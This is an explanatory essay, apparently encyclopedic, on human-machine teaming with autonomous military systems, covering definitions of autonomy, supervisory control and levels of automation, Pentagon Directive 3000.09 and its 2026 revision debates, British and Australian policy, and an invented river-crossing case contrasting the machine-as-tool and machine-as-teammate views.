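# Human-Machine Teaming with Autonomous Military Systems

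## What human-machine teaming means in the military

In the military, human-machine teaming means humans and autonomous systems working interdependently on a common task over time. An autonomous system is a machine that selects some of its own actions after a human has activated it or set its task. Some are vehicles, aircraft or boats, and others are programs that sort intelligence or draft plans for a commander. The term's appeal comes from its association with human teams, whose members share a purpose and answer to one another for what they do. Whether a machine can do either is disputed, and the answer affects, among other things, how far a soldier should rely on the machine and who is to blame when it kills the wrong person.

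### Command, intent and orders

Armies directed subordinates who acted out of sight long before they had robots, and the debate about machines uses the same terms. One of these terms is command and control (C2), which means the authority a designated commander has over assigned forces and the means of directing them. A commander whose radios have failed still has that authority but has lost much of the means to direct those forces.

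An order usually contains both a task and the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan fails. For example, a sergeant's task might be to take a hill by six, and the intent to stop the enemy's observers from seeing the road. If the sergeant finds the hill empty and the observers on the next ridge, the intent helps the sergeant work out what to do. In mission command, a style of command that relies on intent, the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how.

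Some official descriptions of machines sound much like mission command. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note for planners of future forces, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which can then choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. A good lieutenant fits that description, but it is much less clear that any machine does. Everyday military usage is far less demanding, and people call a robot autonomous if it runs for a long time, reacts sensibly to its surroundings and needs little watching.

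### Remote control, automation and autonomy

The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, is the standard example of remote control. Its crew flies it from a ground station over a data link and makes the decisions a pilot on board would make.

Automation means that a machine follows fixed rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships use against incoming missiles, is an example, and the UK Ministry of Defence calls it "very highly automated".

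People can predict an autonomous machine's overall activity but not necessarily each action. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, is a recent example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target to dive into. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut its radio link.

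The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The full wording, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override. Phalanx would seem to meet this definition when left to fire by itself. The British definition depends on what the machine can understand and the American one on what the human still has to do, so the same gun can be autonomous under one and not the other. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that there is no agreed boundary and that some uses of the word "autonomous" cover even a landmine. It also recalls that Nevada legislators, in a law for driverless cars, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes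 artificial intelligence for human decisions. They found that they had restricted the sale of ordinary cars with anti-lock brakes and crash avoidance, and swiftly repealed the law.

The ministry's solution is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree that can differ between functions. A drone may navigate by itself but still wait for a human before it fires. Most of the debate is about firing, where the usual terms describe the human's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch and stop the machine but need not approve its actions. When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves the machine's actions or watches to stop it.

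Which of these applies depends on more than engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission while a human supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that when the drone finds a possible target, the operator still makes the final decision, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security sensibly concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on a choice to let it act. An army can reverse that choice without changing the hardware, perhaps in the middle of a war.

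### What a soldier may work with

So far, ground robots have mostly done heavy or dangerous work. ADS's *British Army launches human machine teaming* (2022) describes a demonstration on Salisbury Plain of an armoured engineering vehicle that can run remotely or autonomously, self-driving vehicles that carry supplies over the last mile to the front, and a robotic vehicle for a platoon. The US Marine Corps has tested a four-legged robot that follows its operator across rough terrain, carrying food and water.

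The best-known pairing in the air is the "loyal wingman". *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes a human pilot who sets tasks for a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft. These fly ahead to scout, jam radars, strike, or act as decoys so that enemy air defences fire and reveal themselves. Australia, Britain, China, India, Russia, Turkey and the United States all had at least one such programme by 2023. The US Air Force calls the uncrewed aircraft collaborative combat aircraft.

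A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves, so a human directs the group rather than each aircraft. This changes the human's job more than wingmen do, because a pilot with three wingmen can still think about each of them, while someone in charge of two hundred drones can only set an area, a purpose and limits.

Human-machine teaming also includes software in headquarters, which fires no weapons but may determine what a commander considers. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses algorithms to detect, tag and trace objects or people in imagery so that human analysts know where to look first. The Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting has used large language models in war games to connect, for instance, information about a region's economy with details about a single country. Human planners then refined their courses of action. The company Scale AI has gone further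 with what it calls "agentic warfare", in which software agents would plan, test and execute actions in several steps. Just Security points out that it is unclear where such agents fall under the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy, which were written for weapons.

### Why armed forces want autonomy

One reason is that radio links break. A remote pilot has to receive video from the aircraft and send it commands almost continuously. A jammer drowns those signals in noise and cuts the pilot off from the aircraft. The more a machine can do with its own sensors and computer, the less radio capacity it needs and the better it copes with jamming, as the UK Ministry of Defence argued in 2018. The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence of this. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators selected targets on screen at airfields deep inside Russia, and each drone could correct its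 flight path and carry on after losing the signal. But the jamming that makes autonomy useful also stops the human from watching the machine or calling it back.

A ship's crew may have seconds to deal with an incoming missile, and requiring a human to approve each shot uses up some of that time. The ministry expects the same problem in contests between software, where detection and deception will run faster than human-operated defences. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) likewise think that teaming needs some autonomy to work when time is short, in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project.

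Finally, autonomy could let a force put more machines in more places without recruiting in proportion, because each drone would no longer need its own pilot. Kaushal and colleagues add that software can take over some staff work, which would let junior commanders control more equipment. They also warn against assuming that armies will shrink, because machines need people to repair and supply them. Drawing on research into controlling several drones at once, the UK Ministry of Defence cautions that as the number of machines per operator rises, any drop in reliability quickly destroys trust, and an operator who has stopped trusting the machines has more work to do.

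### From the Third Offset to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense in the mid-2010s, did much to popularize the phrase through what he called the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy uses a different kind of strength to counter an opponent's advantage. The United States had responded to the Soviet Union's larger forces with nuclear weapons and then, once the Soviets reached nuclear parity in the 1970s, with precision-guided munitions. By 2015, rivals had precision weapons of their own. Defense News' *Human-machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015) reports a London speech that September in which Work said the next offset would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming".

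Two months later Work was using the term "human-machine teaming" and explaining it through chess. Garry Kasparov had lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, but chess players later teamed humans with computers and called the combination a "centaur". Freedberg (2015) wrote in *Centaur Army* that the idea appealed to the Pentagon because China could copy or steal American technology but could not do the same with American people. Work presented the strategy as a bet, saying in DSIAC's *DOD’s Third Offset Strategy* (2016) that it "basically hypothesizes" that artificial intelligence and autonomy will bring a new era of collaboration and combat teaming.

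Work kept those two things apart. As European-Security's *Deputy Secretary* records, collaboration meant machines helping people to make timelier decisions, and combat teaming meant crewed and uncrewed systems working together. Later writers have drawn the line in other places or dropped it:

- The UK Ministry of Defence describes teaming broadly, as "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems", and includes command software.
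- *From Tools to Teammates*, an Australian Army occasional paper, has a similar formula but limits it to soldiers and autonomous systems.
- Kaushal and colleagues reserve "collaboration" for mental work such as decision-making and "teaming" for tasks in physical space, though they expect advanced systems to mix the two.
- Nurkin and Siegel want the US Department of Defense to use one term for all of it, software without a body included. In their account a team has humans, machines with a degree of agency, interactions and interfaces.
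- In Britain, Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, a note for a defence project on future command and control, ask how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" decide, which places the team in the headquarters and not on the battlefield.

Kaushal and colleagues give the most demanding of these accounts. They write that teaming involves a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator sends a drone into contested airspace under certain rules, the drone classifies targets by itself, and its reports change the operator's next decision. Artillery has no such loop, because the gunner knows what the gun can do and the gun produces no behaviour or information of its own for the gunner to take into account. By this test, a bomb-disposal robot on a cable is probably a tool, though it would count as part of the team under the British ministry's "integration".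 Two officials who both say that their army practises human-machine teaming may therefore be describing quite different things.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the largest American reorganisation around autonomous military systems. Its name does not include the word "human". *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of robotic and autonomous equipment across the force, and that each military department would introduce new occupational specialties for people who work with that equipment. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of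 Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command.

The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November 2026, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs legislation from Congress, although according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes none. The command's mission statement is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in quantity and "winning the cost exchange". Work had argued for teaming by pointing to the quality of American soldiers, but the new statement does not specify what the soldiers beside the machines are supposed to do.

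### A river crossing

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A platoon leader must secure a river crossing before dawn. Higher command wants a battalion's vehicles to be able to cross without coming under fire from either bank. Besides the platoon's soldiers, the leader has two operators, four ground robots (two carrying supplies and two carrying machine guns) and eight drones (six for scouting and two carrying explosives). Each operator looks after two robots and four drones, and a planning program at battalion headquarters suggests routes and targets whenever messages can get through. The enemy is jamming the radio, so links drop for minutes at a time and nobody can tell when they will return. During one of these gaps, an armed drone over the far bank detects what its software classifies as a mortar team.

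Some see the drone as a tool under command, which should do only what the leader allowed before the link went down, and every decision it carries out is the leader's. Others see it as a teammate, or a potential one, which should act on the leader's intent as a capable corporal would and keep its partners informed. A third group compares the leader to the handler of a trained dog, who knows the animal's habits, relies on it within its training and does not expect it to understand the war. The planning program suggests a less familiar arrangement, in which the machine has the better picture of the situation and directs the soldiers. The demand for meaningful human control applies across these views. It requires that humans have the time, information and means to make the morally weighty decisions themselves. The U.S. Department of Defense uses a looser phrase for its own weapons, "appropriate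 levels of human judgment".

The views differ on four questions. The first is mutual understanding, or whether the leader can predict what the drone will do once it is out of contact and whether anything in its software corresponds to the leader's intent. The second is oversight, since two operators have twelve machines to watch and some act faster than a person can follow. The third is performance, or whether the mixed platoon takes the crossing with fewer losses than soldiers or machines would alone. The fourth is responsibility. If the mortar team turns out to be a family with a cart, someone has to answer for the deaths, and the candidates include the operator, the platoon leader, the officer who approved the drone for use and the company that built it.

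## The machine as a tool under command

On the tool view, the armed drone over the far bank poses no new kind of problem. If it finds a mortar team that nobody has cleared it to attack, it should film the team, keep flying and report when the radio works again.

### The case for calling it equipment

One argument for treating an autonomous machine as a tool is that it can't hold authority the way a commander does. A commander holds authority by law and appointment, can lose it, and can go to prison for abusing it. Whatever the machine does, someone built it, approved it, launched it or set its task, and an army that thinks of it as equipment has a reason to keep track of who did what.

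Equipment also has limits that people can test. Engineers can fly a drone hundreds of times against decoys and jammers and count how often it leaves its assigned area. They can write the result into a manual, ground the whole fleet after a fault and test again after a software change, as armies already do with aircraft and missiles.

The last argument for treating the machine as a tool concerns the word "teammate." Soldiers rely on teammates to notice when an order has stopped making sense. If they expect the same of a machine that cannot do this, they will check it less than they should.

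The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a fuller version of this argument in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He argues that designers who want to build a teammate try to imitate cooperation between people and neglect what computers do far better than people, such as searching huge databases, sensing what no human can sense and displaying a great deal of information on one screen. Shneiderman prefers a "tele-bot", a machine that extends a person's reach while the person stays in charge and can see what is going on. His model is the surgical robot, which steadies the surgeon's movements and scales them down, while the surgeon performs the operation and answers for it. Human teammates share responsibility, and Shneiderman worries that people who think of a machine as a teammate will hand it some of theirs.

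In a 2020 article, Ben Shneiderman treats human control and computer automation as two separate scales, so a good design can score high on both. A digital camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture and the moment. One of his warnings is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. The example is good evidence for his point about control, since Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. It is weaker evidence against the word "teammate", because nobody had described the software to the pilots as a teammate.

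### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a machine does much of its own work while a human sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan developed the idea at MIT in the 1960s while studying how to operate mechanical arms at a distance. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so someone on Earth steering an arm there would have to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then move again. They proposed giving the distant machine its own computer and sending it short goals that it could pursue without waiting for signals from Earth.

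Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into five steps. At the river crossing they would go roughly like this:

1. Planning: the operator studies the map and decides which stretch of the far bank the drones should search, and what they should do if the link drops.
2. Teaching: the operator enters that plan in a form the drones' computers can execute, such as a boundary, a height and a list of objects to look for.
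3. Monitoring: the drones fly themselves, and the operator watches their positions, their fuel or battery and what they have found.
4. Intervening: the operator changes the plan, takes over one drone by hand or calls it back.
5. Learning: afterwards, the operator and the unit work out what went wrong and change the next plan.

Two control loops run at once. The drone corrects its course many times a second, while the operator may give it a new instruction every few minutes. This lets one person supervise several machines, up to a limit.

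When a drone is jammed, its operator can no longer monitor it or intervene. The operator's control is then limited to the planning and teaching done beforehand, and so to the situations the operator anticipated.

### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about undersea robots, set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a human and a computer. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the list in 2000, and it runs roughly as follows:

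1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
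10. It decides and acts with no regard to the human.

The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, nobody can stop an action before it happens, though someone who hears about it may be able to stop the next one.

A drone does several things, so a single level of automation cannot describe all of it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set a different level for each stage. The drone at the crossing might search and classify with almost no human help, only suggest a target, and then home in on it automatically once the operator approves. Parasuraman and his colleagues were most cautious about automating the choice of action. Where a wrong choice would have serious consequences and the automation is imperfect, they advised keeping that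 stage at a low or moderate level, even if a computer gathers and analyses the information.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department abandon levels of autonomy. Its main complaint was that they direct attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together to get something done. It also objected that a machine does not stay at one level, since different functions run with different amounts of human involvement at the same time and the mix changes during a mission. The board added that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

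The four-stage model solves part of this problem, because it lets each function have its own level of automation. It does not account for change over time, which matters a great deal under jamming, when a drone that waits for approval at 04:40 may have lost contact with its operator by 04:41. The levels are still a handy way to describe a single decision, but they are close to useless as a label for a weapon.

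### Delegating by plays

Christopher Miller and Parasuraman proposed a more practical scheme, borrowed from American football, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). In football, a short call is enough to direct every player because the team has already learned the play, and players can adjust within it. An operator could call a play for a group of robots in the same way. If the standard version does not fit, the operator can set a route, forbid an area, require a particular step or state which of two aims matters more.

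Miller and Parasuraman acknowledged that an operator who spells out everything has a lot of work, while one who leaves the details to the machine has less work but is less sure what the machine will do. A play lets the operator choose how much detail to specify and change that choice during the mission.

Some experimental support for flexible delegation comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game in which a person directs a team of robots trying to capture the other side's flag. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 2005 that people did better when they could mix automated plays with manual control of single robots than when they had only one or the other. The game had working communications, so the result does not show that flexible delegation works under jamming.

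A play for the river crossing might look like this:

- Name: Watch the far bank.
- Purpose: stop mortars on the far bank from firing on vehicles as they cross.
- Machines: two scouting drones and one drone carrying explosives.
- Place: a box 600 metres wide and 400 metres deep, starting at the water's edge. The farmhouse and everything within 150 metres of it are outside the box.
- Time: 04:30 to 05:15. The drones then fly back, whatever they have found.
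- Target: one mortar that an operator has marked on the screen. If the link drops after that, the armed drone may still attack it, provided that it has stayed in sight and has not moved more than 20 metres.
- Otherwise: record, do not attack, and report when the link returns.

The mortar team in the example appeared after the link had dropped, so no operator had marked it and this play does not allow an attack. The leader could widen the target line to "any mortar seen firing from inside the box", which would protect the vehicles better but also let the drone choose whom to kill.

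Some of these limits are more reliable than others. Time limits and boundaries are easy to test, although a drone that navigates by satellite may lose track of its boundary if the enemy also jams that signal. It is much harder to establish that the drone can tell a mortar from a drainpipe, because nobody can test it on every pipe, from every angle and in every kind of light.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

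The Pentagon has written much of the tool view into policy. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, covers design, testing and use. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | What the weapon does | Is senior review necessary? | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | No, if it has no autonomous mode | The explosive drone attacks the mortar that the operator marked |
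| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in before it does unacceptable damage | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment | A robot's gun shoots down drones coming at it while an operator watches |
| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further operator intervention | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | The explosive drone attacks any mortar it sees firing while the link is down |

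Changing the target line in the play would therefore move the same drone from one category to another. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of target, such as "any mortar", does not qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank.

All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. The directive does require a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else break off or request more input. A drone whose communications are jammed cannot request input, so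 it must break off if it cannot stay within those limits. Trained operators must also be able to understand a weapon's controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.

The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, although people in the Pentagon have often thought so. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel working on defences against drones who said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS calls the colonel "simply wrong". It was discussing the 2012 version, but the 2023 text contains no such requirement either. Even so, in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe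 what the armed forces do, but one of the directive's categories is for weapons that attack without further human input.

The testing rules are more detailed. Developers must test hardware and software, look for unanticipated behaviour and try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must show that they can reprogram it quickly when it does something unintended, and later software changes require new tests. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

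Senior officials must also approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. The reviewers check the design, the legal review, the test plans or results, and whether the weapon accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

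The directive rules out very little. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it prohibits no particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the department with taking the matter seriously, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the review works. Officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through it. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber operations or software that is not part of a weapon. The scouting drones and the planning program at battalion headquarters are therefore exempt, even if the program's suggestion leads to the explosive drone being sent across the river.

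### The 2026 revision and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), on AI in national security. It requires the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The new version should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that systems in the field should be "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability. These aims fit the view of the machine as a tool. But the memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could easily be read to include senior review.

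The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the January 2023 text remains the public version. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the tests or the reviews have become weaker.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego raised that possibility in a letter to Hegseth, warning that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an incident on an ally's territory, in the hope that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and briefed allies on autonomous weapons passing through their territory.

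Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy. He has a point, because soldiers have good reason to reject a weapon that might hit them. But their own safety gives them less reason to worry about civilians, and Gallego had asked about both groups. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions on the use of force into law.

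In its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already tried to turn the directive's review process into law and to say more about what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. The draft would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would set up a store of reports on failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. As NOTUS describes it, the draft would also apply beyond weapons, barring the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would cover the program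 at battalion headquarters.

The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, not slow it down. The Arms Control Association also points out that the office in charge of the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The draft includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Other members of Congress wanted firmer rules. Gizmodo reports that a bill from Senator Adam Schiff would give a human commander the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes. That rule would make the wider version of the river play illegal, whereas the committee's draft might not. However, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*,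 reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene.

The defence bill was not yet law in early December. The House had passed its own version on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. The House released one the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two sides had not settled everything. The provisions on autonomous weapons described here come from the committee's June draft, which the negotiators could change.

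### The British and Australian formulas

Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase it adopted in its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. People can be involved by watching the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, which missile defence may require.

In a paper for UN talks in 2019, Australia explained that it controls weapons through a "system of control", which runs from legal review and design through testing and training to rules of engagement and the planning of a particular attack. On this account, human control builds up over all these stages and does not have to depend entirely on any one of them.

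The three countries agree on more than their wording suggests. Each allows people to exercise control before launch, and none requires a human to approve every attack. They differ in how easily an outsider could check compliance. The American directive names the officials who must sign and the weapons exempt from their review. An auditor of the Australian system could check whether each stage took place. The British phrase is the hardest to audit, since almost any arrangement is appropriate in some context. Unlike the American directive, however, British policy includes an objection in principle to a type of weapon.

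### When the maker sets limits

The tool view assumes that the buyer decides how to use the tool. In early 2026 one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, disputed this. It had set limits on the use of its model Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) traces the dispute to the Pentagon's use of AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. By February the company and the Pentagon were disagreeing publicly.

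The department holds the operator and the chain of command, not the software, responsible for lawful use, its official told NOTUS. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

Treating a machine as equipment still allows its maker to set limits on its use, as makers of ordinary equipment routinely do. An aircraft manufacturer publishes a maximum speed, and a pilot who exceeds it may damage the wings. A developer who thinks a model is too unreliable to choose targets is giving the same sort of warning. An objection to autonomous killing as such is different, because it would still stand if the model were perfectly reliable. The tool view gives an army no reason to defer to that objection. On this view, it seems odd for a company that nobody elected to have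 a say in military operations, and a commander needs to know that a weapon will work when the order comes.

### A tool that interprets its orders

Unlike a hammer, the drone in the river play has a few orders to interpret, since it must work out whether the object below is still the mortar the operator marked. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks in the area. A human chose the formation, but nobody has looked at an individual tank in its new position and decided to destroy it.

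A defender of the tool view can reply that the brigade wrote a bad instruction, and should have told the swarm to fly home if the formation broke up. This is a good answer when people can foresee the problem, but they often cannot, which is why armies invented commander's intent.

Weapons have interpreted signals for decades, and people still treat them as tools rather than colleagues. The Israeli Harpy drone has been finding and attacking radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Although the Harpy selects its own target, it is a tool because its operators know what it responds to. It may attack a radar that transmits in the area, and if nothing transmits, it has nothing to attack.

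Problems arise when the meaning of an order depends on judgment. Suppose the platoon leader could type "keep the crossing safe" and the drone's software turned the phrase into targets. The leader would still have authority over the drone and would still have sent it. But the test results would be much less useful for predicting what it will do next, because testers can try only a small sample of the situations in which the phrase might apply. The leader would be relying on the drone's interpretation of the order, much as they would rely on a corporal's, but the drone would lack a corporal's training and fear of a court martial.

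The tool view describes well who is in charge, but it describes how the machine will behave only while people give orders in terms they can test, such as a boundary, a time, a radar signal or a marked object. An army can insist on such terms, and there are good reasons to do so for lethal force, but people will sometimes die as a result. At the river, the mortar may open fire on the first vehicles while the drone circles above, filming it without attacking because it is unmarked.

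## The machine as a teammate

People who want machines to be teammates think a drone should be able to make the same inferences as a soldier. A corporal watching the far bank would not just film a mortar while it fired on the first vehicles. The corporal would know that the platoon is there to get vehicles across, and that the mortar was unmarked only because nobody had seen it in time.

### When the orders run out

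Adding rules to an order helps only in situations that somebody anticipated, and if the list is long, the platoon leader also has to check that the rules do not conflict. Commander's intent is shorter and covers more situations, provided that the recipient can work out what it requires.

Since the nineteenth century, when armies became too large for commanders to direct closely, they have relied on officers who can predict one another's actions. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke selected and trained officers so strictly that they were nearly interchangeable, and each could predict what the others would do without hearing from them. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, take this as a model for units that jamming has cut off from one another. They want software to help those units predict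 each other.

Teaming matters most in open-ended missions, where nobody can specify everything in advance, according to *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021). The paper compares an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. The autopilot never needs to interpret its orders. It does one predictable thing that the pilot can easily check, so the pilot relies on it without hesitation. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone as wingman, and would want to know whether the drone will help when needed, whether it detects the same threats, and whether the two can communicate well enough when the situation changes.

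### Roles that follow the task

McDowell and colleagues propose that people and software share the work in the headquarters of the future, in proportions that depend on the task's complexity, the time available and the certainty of the information. They reject two common plans, which are to give the staff better tools but leave their jobs much as they are, or to replace many of the staff with software.

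At the crossing, software could count the vehicles in a drone's video by itself, because the task is simple and mistakes are easy to find. The platoon leader could work out the route with the planning program the evening before, when there is time to consider alternatives. The scheme is hardest to apply to the armed drone over the far bank, because the decision is complex and uncertain enough to involve a human, but there is little time to wait for one and jamming prevents the drone from reaching one.

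Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) object to the usual way of dividing work, in which designers list what humans and machines each do well and assign jobs accordingly. They argue that such lists limit what designers can imagine each side doing, and that the division should depend on the task. For example, software may be the quickest way to analyse a large amount of data, but a person may still have to explain what the result means in context. They expect software to prepare some orders and plans with little oversight, while people keep the critical decisions and the assessments that call for judgment. That boundary will be hard to maintain, because drafting three plans for a commander means discarding others, which also takes judgment.

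The laboratory's main example is an imaginary planning system called the Intelligent Course of Action Suite. "Course of action" is the military term for a possible plan. Staffs now develop, analyse and compare plans largely in sequence, but the suite would do all three at once and update the results as reports came in. A planner could state an objective, rule out flying below a certain height over mountains, or give more weight to avoiding casualties. A fictional sergeant in the paper highlights part of a plan and says "good", "bad" or "fix that", and the software revises the plan and shows how the risks have changed. The planner and the software could each request help from the other, and people would make the final choice.

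In another scene from the paper, jamming cuts off a major's unit earlier than expected, and the unit's local copy of the suite suggests new plans. The cautious one, Alpha, would achieve only part of the mission, but the other units' software is very likely to suggest it too. Bravo would achieve the whole mission, but a battalion far to the west probably lacks the sensor data its software would need to suggest that plan. Then a captain elsewhere gets a short message through to the battalion, Bravo's estimated chance of success rises, and the major orders it. Like one of Moltke's officers, the major chooses a plan partly by predicting what absent colleagues are likely to do.

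In this story, the software's guess about the battalion is correct. But when the unit reviews the mission, it finds that the software's estimates of the enemy had ruled out jamming from the enemy's actual position. Software that is so wrong about the enemy could also be wrong about friendly units, and several units might then confidently carry out different plans. Drafting plans is much less speculative than the rest, since a companion paper describes a plan generator built on a large language model.

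McDowell and colleagues also assume that the most capable AI will be closer to an "alien" intelligence than to an animal one, and so hard for people to understand. This is awkward for their proposal, which depends on people and machines predicting each other. They propose that soldiers teach the system continually, with more supervision whenever it enters a new environment, and that trained leaders control when it learns and from what. That could work between missions, but it offers little help to a platoon that meets something new during one.

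### Who may act first

In a mixed-initiative arrangement, unlike supervisory control, either side may start an action, but the human keeps final authority. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that takes over some decisions without asking when its operator is overloaded and returns them when the workload falls. Another example is a defence system that fires at an incoming missile if the time for a human decision runs out, which is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

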